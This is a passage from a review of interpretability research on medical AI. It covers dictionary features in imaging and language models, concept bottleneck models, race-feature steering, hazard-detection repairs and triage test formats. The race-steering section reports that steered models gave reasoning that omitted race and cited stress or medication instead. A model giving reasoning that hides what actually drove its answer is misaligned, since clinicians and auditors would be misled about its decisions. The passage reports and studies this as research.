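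The best reconstruction captured 94.1% of the variation in BiomedParse's activity (R² = 0.941). For DINOv3, the figure was 65% to 84%, depending on the settings. Ten BiomedParse features recovered 87.8% of the full network's AUC on tasks such as recognising anatomy.

The 87.8% figure overstates how much the ten features recover of the full network's performance, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The full network scored 0.907, so guessing would "recover" 55% of that score. The ten features reached about 0.80 (0.878 × 0.907), which is 73% of the way from guessing to the full network. That is still a lot of information for ten numbers, down from an original 1,536.

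An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct meaningless activity accurately, so a high reconstruction score is not enough to show that its features are useful. As a control, Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, which had learned nothing. The best of these captured 91.5% of the variation in the copy's activity, but the features reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65.

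The scans show only normal anatomy, so the study supports the claim that features can identify body parts and types of scan, but it does not test whether they can identify disease.

Renzulli and colleagues did look at disease, in the chest X-ray network they had tested for addition. Their dictionary was 16 times as long as the network's own list of 512 numbers, and about 30% of its features never became active. Bouzid and colleagues studied MAIRA-2, which combines images and text. All three teams had a language model write the feature labels and then tested the labels with a language model too:

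| Study | Test of the labels | Result | Result by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | Choose the right description from five, for the 100 most promising features of each network | 70 right for BiomedParse, 83 for DINOv3 | 20 right |
| Renzulli and colleagues | Use the description to pick out the X-rays that activate the feature | 21 distinct features above 70% accuracy | 50% accuracy |
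| Bouzid and colleagues | Use the description to predict whether the feature is active | 288 of 16,384 features with an F1 score above 0.75 | F1 of about 0.5 |

(The F1 score is an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that stays low if either is low.)

Renzulli and colleagues found only two descriptions that scored above 70% when they applied the same test to the network's raw numbers. The dictionary provided 16 times as many chances to find one, which explains some of the difference, but a larger share of its features also had high accuracy. Most of the 21 scored between 70% and 75%, so those labels misdescribe the features on at least a quarter of the images.

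Several labels also combine a disease with its treatment. One includes both "severe right-sided pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and "multiple lines/tubes in place". Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the feature may be a shortcut that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung. An auditor can use the label to choose which part of the image to edit to test this.

For MAIRA-2, 46% of the features scored below 0.5, no better than guessing. The 1.8% that scored well include features for chest tubes being placed or removed, for a twisted or calcified aorta, and for the word "however" in a report. Some are near duplicates, such as two for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. The feature descriptions tended to be too broad. GPT-4o wrote them from the text alone because Bouzid and colleagues doubted that it could read X-rays reliably. A description may therefore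 miss whatever in the image activated the feature.

These results suggest that developers can do a limited version of the first task, which is to find where a model relies on the wrong cues before it is released. They can extract a few hundred readable features from a radiology model and search them for tubes, scanner marks and writing habits. They can't treat the search as complete, because nearly half the features in the dictionary have no usable label.

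### Clinical concept centres

Hospital records offer a way round labels written by a language model. Medical coders read the notes from each hospital stay and assign diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which groups them into broad chapters such as circulatory or respiratory disease. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used the main code of 8,617 discharge summaries to label features in 11 openly available language models from the Qwen and Gemma families. For each of 17 chapters, they calculated a direction:

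direction = W_dec × (average z for notes in the chapter − average z for other notes)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these directions clinical concept centres. The best single feature for each chapter distinguished its notes from others fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. The features also seem to respond to more than disease names. In the Qwen family, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated two or three of a chapter's ten most discriminating features, a note from a neighbouring chapter activated fewer than one on average, and sentences about sport or food activated almost none.

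To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers asked each model to choose the correct chapter for a note from 17 lettered options. They added that chapter's direction to the model's activity at the last token before the answer and measured how much the probability of the correct letter changed. They used half of the notes to choose the layer and strength, and the other half to measure the effect.

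A boost of this kind could have uninteresting causes, so they planned four controls: directions built from shuffled labels, the direction of a wrong chapter, random directions of the same strength, and the direction that most directly raises the correct letter. The last of these did not reproduce the effect, so the chapter directions are not merely pushing the model to print a letter. The comparison with random directions gave more mixed results. Six of the 11 models show the range:

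| Model | Probability of the correct letter before | Change | Change compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 points | +5.7 points |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 44.3% | +1.5 points | +1.1 points |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 49.6% | +1.9 points | +2.5 points |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.6 points | −0.3 points |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.1 points | 0.0 points |

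(The last column can exceed the one before it because random directions made some models worse.)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that both model families causally use the concept centres. That seems right for the Qwen models, but the effects in the Gemma models are small, and for two of those models the confidence interval includes zero. The poor result for MedGemma-4B-it may be due to the dictionary, which the team borrowed from the general model on which MedGemma is based.

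The task is also easier than diagnosis, because the summaries still contained the discharge diagnosis and a model only had to assign it to the right chapter. The printed prompt also pairs several chapters with the wrong code numbers. For example, it lists circulatory diseases as 460 to 519, which are the ICD-9 codes for respiratory diseases. The notes themselves are probably labelled correctly, since the prompt pairs "sense organs" with the very common circulatory codes, yet only 89 notes fall under that chapter. But if the models were given the prompt as printed, the errors may have lowered their scores.

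Finding a concept at a layer is poor evidence that changing it there would alter the model's answer. The chapters were almost equally easy to detect at every depth, but adding the direction had a large effect only at some depths. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference between the weakest and strongest effects was 28 percentage points at the responsive layers and 2 points at other layers where the chapter was just as easy to detect.

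Conversely, one medical model, II-Medical-8B, gave the same letter for roughly 98% of notes, even though its internal activity separated the chapters more clearly than that of any other model tested. A clinician who saw the correct disease feature next to this model's answer would have been wrong to treat the feature as support for the answer.

Free text gave smaller effects in the same direction. With the correct direction active throughout, three models named the right chapter in one to two more cases per hundred, and a wrong chapter's direction made them worse. (Whether such steering can repair a clinical model's errors is a separate question.)

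The team also tested whether the features predict what clinicians prefer. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared pairs of answers to 38 cases without knowing how the model had been prompted. Excluding ties, they preferred the answer with stronger activity in the musculoskeletal features in 56% of comparisons, which could easily be chance. This rose to 76% (38 of 50 judgements) in the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity. With so few judgements from only two people, the result justifies a larger study but not a firm conclusion.

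### Activity the dictionary misses

An autoencoder with an R² of 0.94 leaves 6% of the variation unexplained, which could include something a clinician cares about. A larger dictionary helps, but it is hard to tell when one is large enough. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), notes that Anthropic believed an earlier dictionary of about 34 million features to be orders of magnitude short of complete. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that dictionaries merge narrow concepts into broader ones, so a rare disease may have no feature of its own.

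In a clinic, this most affects claims that something played no part in a recommendation. An auditor can soundly report that a feature for the patient's race was active and that inhibiting it changed the recommendation. But finding no active feature for race doesn't show that race played no part, because it may have influenced the recommendation through activity that the dictionary missed. A better way to check is to change the patient's race in the prompt, as in the tests of written reasoning.

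### Disagreement over labels

Expert labels would be better than labels from a language model, but experts disagree. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that is active when a chart mentions chest pain, the ST segment of a heart tracing, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" (heart attack) and another "unstable angina". The distinction matters because heart muscle dies in a heart attack but not in unstable angina. Nothing in the model shows which label is right. Neither may be right if the feature responds to any workup for a suspected heart problem.

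They propose that teams keep every physician's label, report how often the physicians agree, and hold practice rounds with written criteria. A senior physician would decide only the cases that remain ambiguous. Using billing codes as labels avoids some of this work, but the codes can also be unreliable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that coders copy some codes from earlier visits or add them for billing. Partly for this reason, their study used only the main code and broad chapters.

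A claim such as "the model considered a heart attack" therefore contains a human judgement about what a feature represents. Anyone who makes such a claim should be able to show which inputs activate the feature, including those that don't fit its label, and how many physicians agreed on that label. The three imaging studies can't yet provide this physician count for any feature.

### Unstable features

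Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, a known problem that Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge. To test their own results, they trained a new dictionary for II-Medical-8B. Its 17 chapter directions had an average similarity of 0.84 to those from the borrowed dictionary, where 1 would mean identical directions. This is reassuring for broad concepts, but each direction averages over many features, so it can stay nearly the same even when the individual features change.

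Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's earlier work on features, this time with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They could extract features and use them to steer the model, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also found it hard to tell features on similar themes apart. This matters in medicine, where many similar findings call for opposite actions. For example, a "high potassium" label would be worse than no label if the feature also responded to low potassium.

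A clinical claim about a feature should therefore specify the model version, the dictionary, the layer and the kind of text it applies to. Instability is a particular problem for the fifth task, noticing when a model's behaviour changes in use. If a hospital monitors 50 features and the supplier updates the model, the old dictionary may fit the new model badly. If the supplier trains a new dictionary, some of the 50 features may no longer exist, and staff can't easily tell whether a change in the readings comes from the model or the dictionary.

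### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a complete and stable dictionary would not guarantee a single explanation. A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that carries out a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, a small early language model, for circuits that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary.

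The researchers found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Each produced the right name every time with all the model's other connections switched off. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. The search penalised overlap, but if there were only one correct mechanism, it should have reappeared anyway. The researchers also found a working circuit with three connections, and when they ruled out any one of the three, the search still found other good circuits.

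GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the task is a grammar exercise, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a large model reading a medical case. If it does apply, the preeclampsia graph gives one true account of how the model could arrive at visual disturbances, and there may be others. It would still be reasonable to claim that the model can reach this question through pregnancy and blood pressure, since the inhibition experiment supports the link from preeclampsia to the question. But the evidence would not show that the model relied only on clinically relevant findings, because a second circuit could run through something irrelevant, such as the wording of the prompt.

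This also complicates the fourth task, giving reasons that someone is accountable for. Two competent auditors could examine the same refusal of care and give the patient different explanations, each supported by a successful experiment. The patient could dispute the facts in either explanation, but correcting them might not change the decision if another circuit leads to the same answer.

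## Correcting a clinical model through its concepts and features

A clinical model is steerable if the people responsible for a patient's care can change one thing about its behaviour without damaging the rest. A radiologist might want to correct a single mistaken finding, such as a "bone spur" that is really a mark on the film. A hospital might want to stop a patient's race from influencing advice about pain relief, or to set a local rule that the model must never suggest penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy to it. (Researchers use "steering" more narrowly, for raising or lowering a model's internal activity along a chosen feature or direction. That is only one way to make such changes.)

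Correcting a model can introduce new errors, which matter as much as the ones it fixes, so an evaluation needs to count both. Suppose a triage model, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, misses 40 of 100 emergencies. After a correction, it catches 15 of those 40 but misses 15 of the 60 it used to catch. It still misses 40 emergencies, and the hospital no longer knows which ones to expect it to miss.

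### Predicting findings before the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network designed so that people can correct its findings. Its first stage predicts a short list of named findings from the image, and its second stage predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone:

findings = g(image)

diagnosis = f(findings)

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a concept bottleneck model that grades knee arthritis on a four-level scale. They used 36,369 X-rays for which radiologists had also graded ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

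To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the second stage uses only two of the findings:

grade = 0.2 + 0.7 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs

If the first stage scores narrowing as 1 and bone spurs as 2, the predicted grade is 1.9. A radiologist who sees that the spurs are an artefact changes the 2 to 0, and the grade falls to 0.9. In the real model the second stage is a small neural network, so the effect of removing the spurs can depend on the other findings, but the radiologist still just replaces one number and runs the second stage again.

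Predicting the findings first did not make the arthritis grades less accurate. The typical error was between 0.418 and 0.435 of a grade, depending on how Koh and colleagues trained the model, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. The approach was less accurate on a second task, identifying bird species from photographs, where the best version was wrong 19.9% of the time and the standard network 17.5%. The researchers also simulated an expert who corrected some of the mistaken findings and, unlike a real radiologist, was always right. With these corrections, accuracy rose well above that of a standard model.

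Each correction applies to only one image. If the same kind of mark appears on the next patient's film, the first stage will probably mistake it for a spur again. Koh and colleagues also warn that a correction is meaningful only if the model's "bone spurs" concept corresponds to actual bone spurs, and that ordinary testing may not show whether it does if the network relies on a shortcut. The method also requires somebody to label the findings on the training images, which takes a lot of skilled work.

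### How information leaks past the findings

The second stage is supposed to receive only the findings from the image. But each finding is passed on as a decimal number, which can carry extra information. Suppose the first stage gives values of 0.02 and 0.11 for two X-rays without bone spurs. A radiologist would read both as "no spurs". If values near 0.11 happen to come from a hospital with sicker patients, the second stage can learn to raise the grade for them, and the list of findings will not show this.

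How easily this happens depends on the training. In the joint version, both stages learn together by minimising:

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the findings

A small λ lets the first stage distort the findings whenever this improves the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues set λ to 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same values and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on them.

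In the independent version, the second stage trains only on the findings that radiologists recorded, so it can't learn to exploit the network's decimals. On the knees, this version had a typical error of 0.435, slightly worse than the joint version's 0.418 but no worse than the standard network's. The slightly larger error seems acceptable because radiologists can correct the list of findings with a better idea of what will happen.

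Leakage makes both corrections and explanations unreliable. If a radiologist changes the spur value from 0.11 to 0, the hidden information about the hospital is also removed, and the grade may change even though both values meant "no spurs". Some designs leak more because they pass the image itself to the second stage along with the findings. In those designs, a spur still affects the diagnosis through the image after the radiologist deletes it from the findings.

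### A race feature in discharge summaries

Most language models have no list of findings to edit, but an auditor can look for a feature that represents the unwanted influence and try to switch it off. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, tried this with race in two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using existing sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features each.

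They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model and recorded each feature's highest value in each summary. They then trained a simple classifier on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or white, with a penalty that limited how many features it used. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier mostly had to rely on other information. The single most predictive feature distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

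The public labels for the features were often wrong for medical text. One feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the discharge summaries it responded to heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as being about highway development, responded to blood flow, because both subjects involve bypasses. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new descriptions from examples in the summaries. Relabelling takes little effort, and a hospital that relied on the original labels would have badly misunderstood some of the features.

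The race feature responded to "Black" and "African-American", and to conditions relatively common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, imprisonment and altercations with police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a more recent model from OpenAI.

To find out whether the feature could affect an answer, they gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They then raised the feature and asked again:

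z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α × z_max

h′ = W z′ + b

Here zᵣ is the value of the race feature, z_max is the largest value of any feature for that input, and α sets the strength of the steering. The other features keep their values. The second line applies the autoencoder's usual reconstruction step to the altered list, and the result, h′, replaces the model's own activity. The researchers used 100 separate accounts to choose an α that would have a strong effect but leave the text fluent.

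Raising the feature increased the share of patients judged at risk by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising features for white patients lowered it by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The prompt required each answer to begin with the patient's race, so a reader could see that the steered model usually took the patient to be Black. But the reasoning that followed left out what had changed the answer, as in the hint tests. Ahsan and Wallace searched it for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, the model cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication instead.

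The experiment doesn't fully isolate race. The feature also responds to police altercations and gunshot wounds, so raising it may have introduced violence directly as well as through the patient's race. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect, because Ahsan and Wallace found suitable features only at a different layer. The safest conclusion is that these models represent Black identity and violence partly along the same direction. Even that is disturbing in a tool that might advise staff about a patient's behaviour.

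### Removing the race feature

Ahsan and Wallace first tested ablation, which set the race feature to zero, on an artificial task. They had the models invent short case histories of patients with a given condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared ablation with a prompt instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics.

| Condition | Share of invented patients who were Black | With the instruction | With the feature ablated |
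|---|---|---|---|
| Past cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation clearly did better than the instruction, but this result did not carry over to more realistic tasks. For these, the researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical copies of real notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also used written cases of patients who needed pain medication and asked whether to prescribe it.

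They measured bias as how much the inserted race changed the log-odds of answering "Yes" rather than "No". Before any correction, the bias on the risk questions ranged from 0.15 to 0.51, always towards "Yes" for Black patients. In an otherwise evenly split model, a bias of 0.15 raises the chance of "Yes" from 50% to about 54%, and 0.51 raises it to about 62%. The larger model was less inclined to prescribe pain medication for Black patients, while the smaller one was more inclined to.

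This time the researchers ablated every race-related feature they could identify, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The bias did not change in three of the five tests. It fell by 0.05 for fibroids, where it had been 0.51, and by 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Ablating features at five layers at once was no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias significantly in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients.

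Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may represent race in one place when a task is simple, but spread it across many features and mix it with clinical concepts when the task involves a full patient record. If that is right, adding more features to the list will eventually do harm. A feature for high blood pressure in pregnancy may carry some information about race, but removing it would make the model worse at recognising that condition. The researchers did not try to make the models blind to race, because some clinical information really is associated with it.

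### Four ways to correct missed emergencies

Removing an unwanted influence might be harder than strengthening a wanted one. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether strengthening information inside a model could help it catch medical hazards it was missing, such as drug interactions, allergic reactions and obstetric emergencies.

The researchers used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from encounters with patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Only 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians decided which cases were hazardous. The models answered in free text, and a program searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

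One of the models, Steerling-8B, has a concept layer of 33,732 medical concepts. It caught 51 of the 144 hazards. The other, Qwen 2.5 7B, is an ordinary open language model and caught 65, or 45%. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on Qwen's internal activity, separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call the 53-point difference between the probe's AUC and the share of hazards Qwen caught a "knowledge-action gap".

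They then tried to close the gap in four ways:

1. In Steerling-8B, they overrode the 20 concepts most closely associated with the type of hazard.
2. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at the average level they reached when the model caught a hazard.
3. They used a technique called the logit lens, which shows what words each layer would produce if the model stopped there, to choose a layer of Qwen. They then added the average difference in activity between caught and missed hazards at that layer, which they call activation patching.
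4. They used the probes to choose a layer and added a "truthfulness separator vector", calculated from the same kind of difference.

The table gives the best result for each method and a control for the first method. The Steerling figures cover only the cases the physician wrote.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
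| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, at high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, at high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Overriding the concepts did more harm than good and worked no better than changing concepts at random. The concept layer seems to have had little effect on the answers, since 99.92% of its values were below 0.01. Basu and colleagues suggest that most of the information bypassed this layer, which would be the leakage problem on a very large scale.

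The last two methods helped. The truthfulness vector gave a net gain of 15 detected hazards, which would take Qwen from 65 to 80 out of 144. At the standard strength, it had fixed five cases and lost five, while a random direction had fixed seven and lost seven. The researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they used to calculate it, so the gain would probably be smaller for new patients. They also report the effects only for hazardous cases. If the vector pushes the model towards raising the alarm, it could add false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, and the great majority of cases in a real clinic are harmless.

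Feature steering changed nothing, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues think the later layers compensated for the change. A poor autoencoder could also explain the result. They trained theirs on 62,662 sets of activity from these 400 cases, whereas Bouzid and colleagues used tens of millions. It also kept an average of 1,455 features active at a time, which is not very sparse. Ahsan and Wallace changed many answers by steering with better autoencoders, so this result doesn't rule out feature steering, but it does show that finding thousands of features associated with an error doesn't guarantee that any of them will fix it.

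The 53-point gap is also less striking than it looks, partly because it subtracts a sensitivity from an AUC, which is a different measure. The probe may also have partly learned to recognise who wrote the case, since two-thirds of the physician's cases were hazardous but only 6% of the real messages were. A classifier given only the source would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so much of the model's apparent knowledge may be in the vocabulary of the case. A probe shows that information is available in the model's activity, but the model may never have inferred that the patient was in danger.

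### Failures produced by the test

It makes sense to check that a triage model is at fault before repairing it. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In that kind of test, models must choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and may not ask questions.

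Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six leading models the same reference cases in several formats. On the four cases behind the 51.6% figure, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them, the models underestimated the urgency 50% of the time if they could answer in free text and 21% of the time if they had to choose a letter.

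All of the free-text "failures" were answers that the judges scored as C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of them told the patient to be seen that day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a blood glucose reading was high. The four-letter scale has no option for that advice. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the format had the opposite effect. Three models chose the emergency letter for an asthma case in at most 24% of runs, but recommended emergency care every time in free text. So neither format consistently produces fewer failures, and a failure rate from either may reflect the test more than the advice.

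The group's follow-up looked for the source of this effect inside three smaller open models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, kept the text of 60 cases identical and changed only whether the prompt ended with multiple-choice instructions. The effect on accuracy again went both ways:

| Model | Multiple choice compared with free text |
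|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 points worse |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 points better |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 points better (possibly chance) |

While each model processed the case, a probe could tell emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.95 or more in both formats. The formats should give similar results here because the models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the case can't affect activity during it. At the last position before the answer, which is more informative, the AUC fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 in the two Gemma models and to about 0.5, or chance level, in Qwen. The medical features the researchers had identified were completely inactive at that position, and features that responded to the multiple-choice instructions were active instead.

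This suggests that at least some triage failures arise when the model turns its reading of the case into an answer. If so, strengthening its medical features would not fix those failures. For Gemma 3 4B, the researchers removed much of the problem by shuffling which letter stood for which option, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8% without changing the model.

Scoring can explain many of the failures in Basu and colleagues' study. The multiple-choice format can't, because the study used free text. The scoring program counted "call your doctor" as catching a hazard, but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When the program used an improved list of phrases, Qwen's score rose from 45% of hazards caught to 73%. So about 40 of the 79 errors the researchers had tried to repair were probably not errors.

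The scoring may have biased the comparison before and after steering, although Basu and colleagues argue that it shouldn't have because the same scoring applied to both. They calculated the truthfulness vector from the difference between "caught" and "missed" cases, and part of that difference was apparently in wording. Adding the vector could therefore have made Qwen more likely to use the phrases on the list without making its advice any more urgent. Their conclusion that current methods can't reliably correct errors still seems reasonable, especially for the concept model, but the study doesn't measure very well how large the fault was or how much of it was repaired.

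### Steering compared with other corrections

A hospital that finds a fault in a language model has at least three alternatives to steering. It can change the instructions in the prompt. It can ask the developer to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. Or it can leave the model unchanged and add a separate fixed rule that checks each answer before anyone sees it.

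| Method | What it changes | Who can do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activity while the model runs | Anyone with access to the model's internals | May have no effect or spoil correct answers |
| Prompting | The instructions | Any user | The model may ignore or over-apply them |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | The developer, or the hospital if the model is open | May alter unrelated behaviour |
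| Outside rule | What happens to the answer | The hospital | Covers only what its authors foresaw |

Prompting has the best results so far for removing an invalid influence, mainly because Ahsan and Wallace tested it directly against ablation on realistic tasks. Prompt wording can also improve a model's general performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave leading models a longer triage instruction that told them to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon a doctor needed to see the patient. This instruction produced the two highest accuracies in their study of test formats, 90.0% and 88.3%, though they ran it only once.

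Prompting is also the cheapest option, and a hospital that rents a model over the internet can use it. But the cocaine result shows an instruction can replace one bias with another. A hospital would need to test each instruction on matched cases for every task, and again when the supplier changes the model.

Fine-tuning might succeed where steering fails, because it changes how the model turns its internal activity into an answer. Basu and colleagues propose it for this reason but did not test it. Training on a few hundred missed emergencies could teach the model to send everyone to hospital, or change its advice on something nobody thought to check. A fine-tuned model is a new model, so the hospital needs new evidence that it works, and regulators may want to review it.

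A rule outside the model is the best way to enforce something that a person can state exactly. A program can block every penicillin prescription for a patient whose allergy field lists the drug, whatever happened inside the model. The diabetes app that the FDA cleared in 2025 similarly leaves the insulin dose to a fixed algorithm. The penicillin rule fails if the allergy appears only in an old letter. Outside rules can also do little to stop race from influencing a model's answers, because no single answer shows that influence.

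Steering has a narrower use at present. Developers can use it to find out how a feature can change an answer, as Ahsan and Wallace did, and then fix the problem another way. Editing a finding in a concept bottleneck model is the only correction discussed here that a clinician could make during a consultation and see take effect immediately.

### Why a revealing feature may not repair the fault

A feature can help detect a fault in a model without offering a way to correct it. Similarly, C-reactive protein is a useful warning because it rises in the blood during many infections, but removing it would not cure the infection. A feature only has to vary with a fault to reveal it, but blocking the feature repairs the fault only if the fault affects the answer through that feature and has no other route.

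The preeclampsia experiment did not show whether a model normally relies on a feature that can control its answer. The race study suggests that it does not always. Raising the feature changed the answer for most patients, but removing it in realistic tasks changed almost nothing.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's bias is the sum of contributions from ten features that each carry some information about race:

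bias = 0.05 + 0.05 + ... + 0.05 = 0.50

Removing one feature reduces the bias to 0.45, which is still nine-tenths of its original size. Raising the same feature to 40 times its usual level adds 1.95, which could easily reverse a decision. An auditor who saw only the second result would wrongly conclude that the feature controls the bias.

In most language models, information removed at one layer may still be available to later ones. Each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers can use directly, so the information may already have passed the layer in another form, or a later layer may recompute it from the text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that their medical features were active during the case but inactive just before the answer, so there was nothing to ablate at that point. When they ablated the features most closely tied to the multiple-choice format, or steered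 against the format's overall direction, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. They describe their features as readouts rather than ways to change the model. However, their interventions were small compared with the model's total activity, so stronger ones might have had more effect.

A concept bottleneck model without leaks is built so that information reaches the diagnosis only through the findings, so correcting a finding has whatever effect the second stage assigns to it. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is trained on a model that is already finished, and nothing in the autoencoder's training ensures that the model's answers depend on the features it finds.

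## What clinicians do when they are shown explanations

A clinician with a patient waiting can seldom correct a model and can usually respond to bad advice only by rejecting it. The second task for transparency is to help clinicians accept more of the correct advice and reject more of the wrong advice.

### How to test whether an explanation helps

Researchers can give clinicians comparable cases under three conditions: no AI, AI advice alone, and AI advice with an explanation. The difference between the first two conditions is the effect of the advice, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. An experiment without the advice-only condition can show that advice with an explanation helps, but the entire benefit may come from the advice.

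Some of the AI's advice also has to be wrong. In a hypothetical example, doctors diagnose 100 cases, and the AI is right about 80 of them.

| Condition | Doctors correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | Doctors correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 15 | 75% |
| AI alone | 70 | 10 | 80% |
| AI with explanation A | 78 | 4 | 82% |
| AI with explanation B | 74 | 14 | 88% |

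Explanation A is merely persuasive. Doctors who see it agree with the AI more often whether or not the AI is right, and their overall accuracy still rises because the AI usually is right. The weakness appears when the AI gets worse. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right:

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

If a distribution shift lowered p from 0.8 to 0.6 and doctors kept responding to the advice as before, they would be right in about 67% of cases with explanation A, which is worse than working alone, and in about 84% with explanation B.

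An experiment that used only correct advice would rank explanation A first. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so its favourable result can't distinguish between the two kinds of explanation.

Some doctors are also better than others, which can distort a comparison between small groups. The intensive care experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reduces this problem by having every doctor work under every condition, with different patients each time. After four practice cases, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, with either no advice, information from human peers, AI advice, or AI advice plus a ranking of the input variables. The peer condition is useful because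 doctors might defer to any second opinion, not just one from a machine.

### Why reported trust is not enough

Asking clinicians whether an explanation makes them trust a system is much easier than measuring whether it improves their decisions. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that suggests which of four treatments a patient needs. The psychologists valued seeing the model's uncertainty and the evidence for and against each prediction. They were willing to rely on the model for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview. Designers can learn from these answers, but the psychologists saw synthetic records, and the researchers did not measure whether their decisions improved.

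*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations raised perceived trust in four of seven imaging studies. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the systems were right. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describes two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, and rightly counts this as a desirable result.

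Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand AI output. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists rated their understanding of six kinds of output, and their ratings were often higher than their measured comprehension.

An explanation can affect doctors' performance without their noticing. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) studied this with chest X-rays. In the study, 220 physicians each read eight X-rays alongside suggestions from a simulated AI (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*), and 132 of them were radiologists (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). The suggestions came with either a local explanation, which highlights part of the image, or a global one, which shows similar images from earlier cases.

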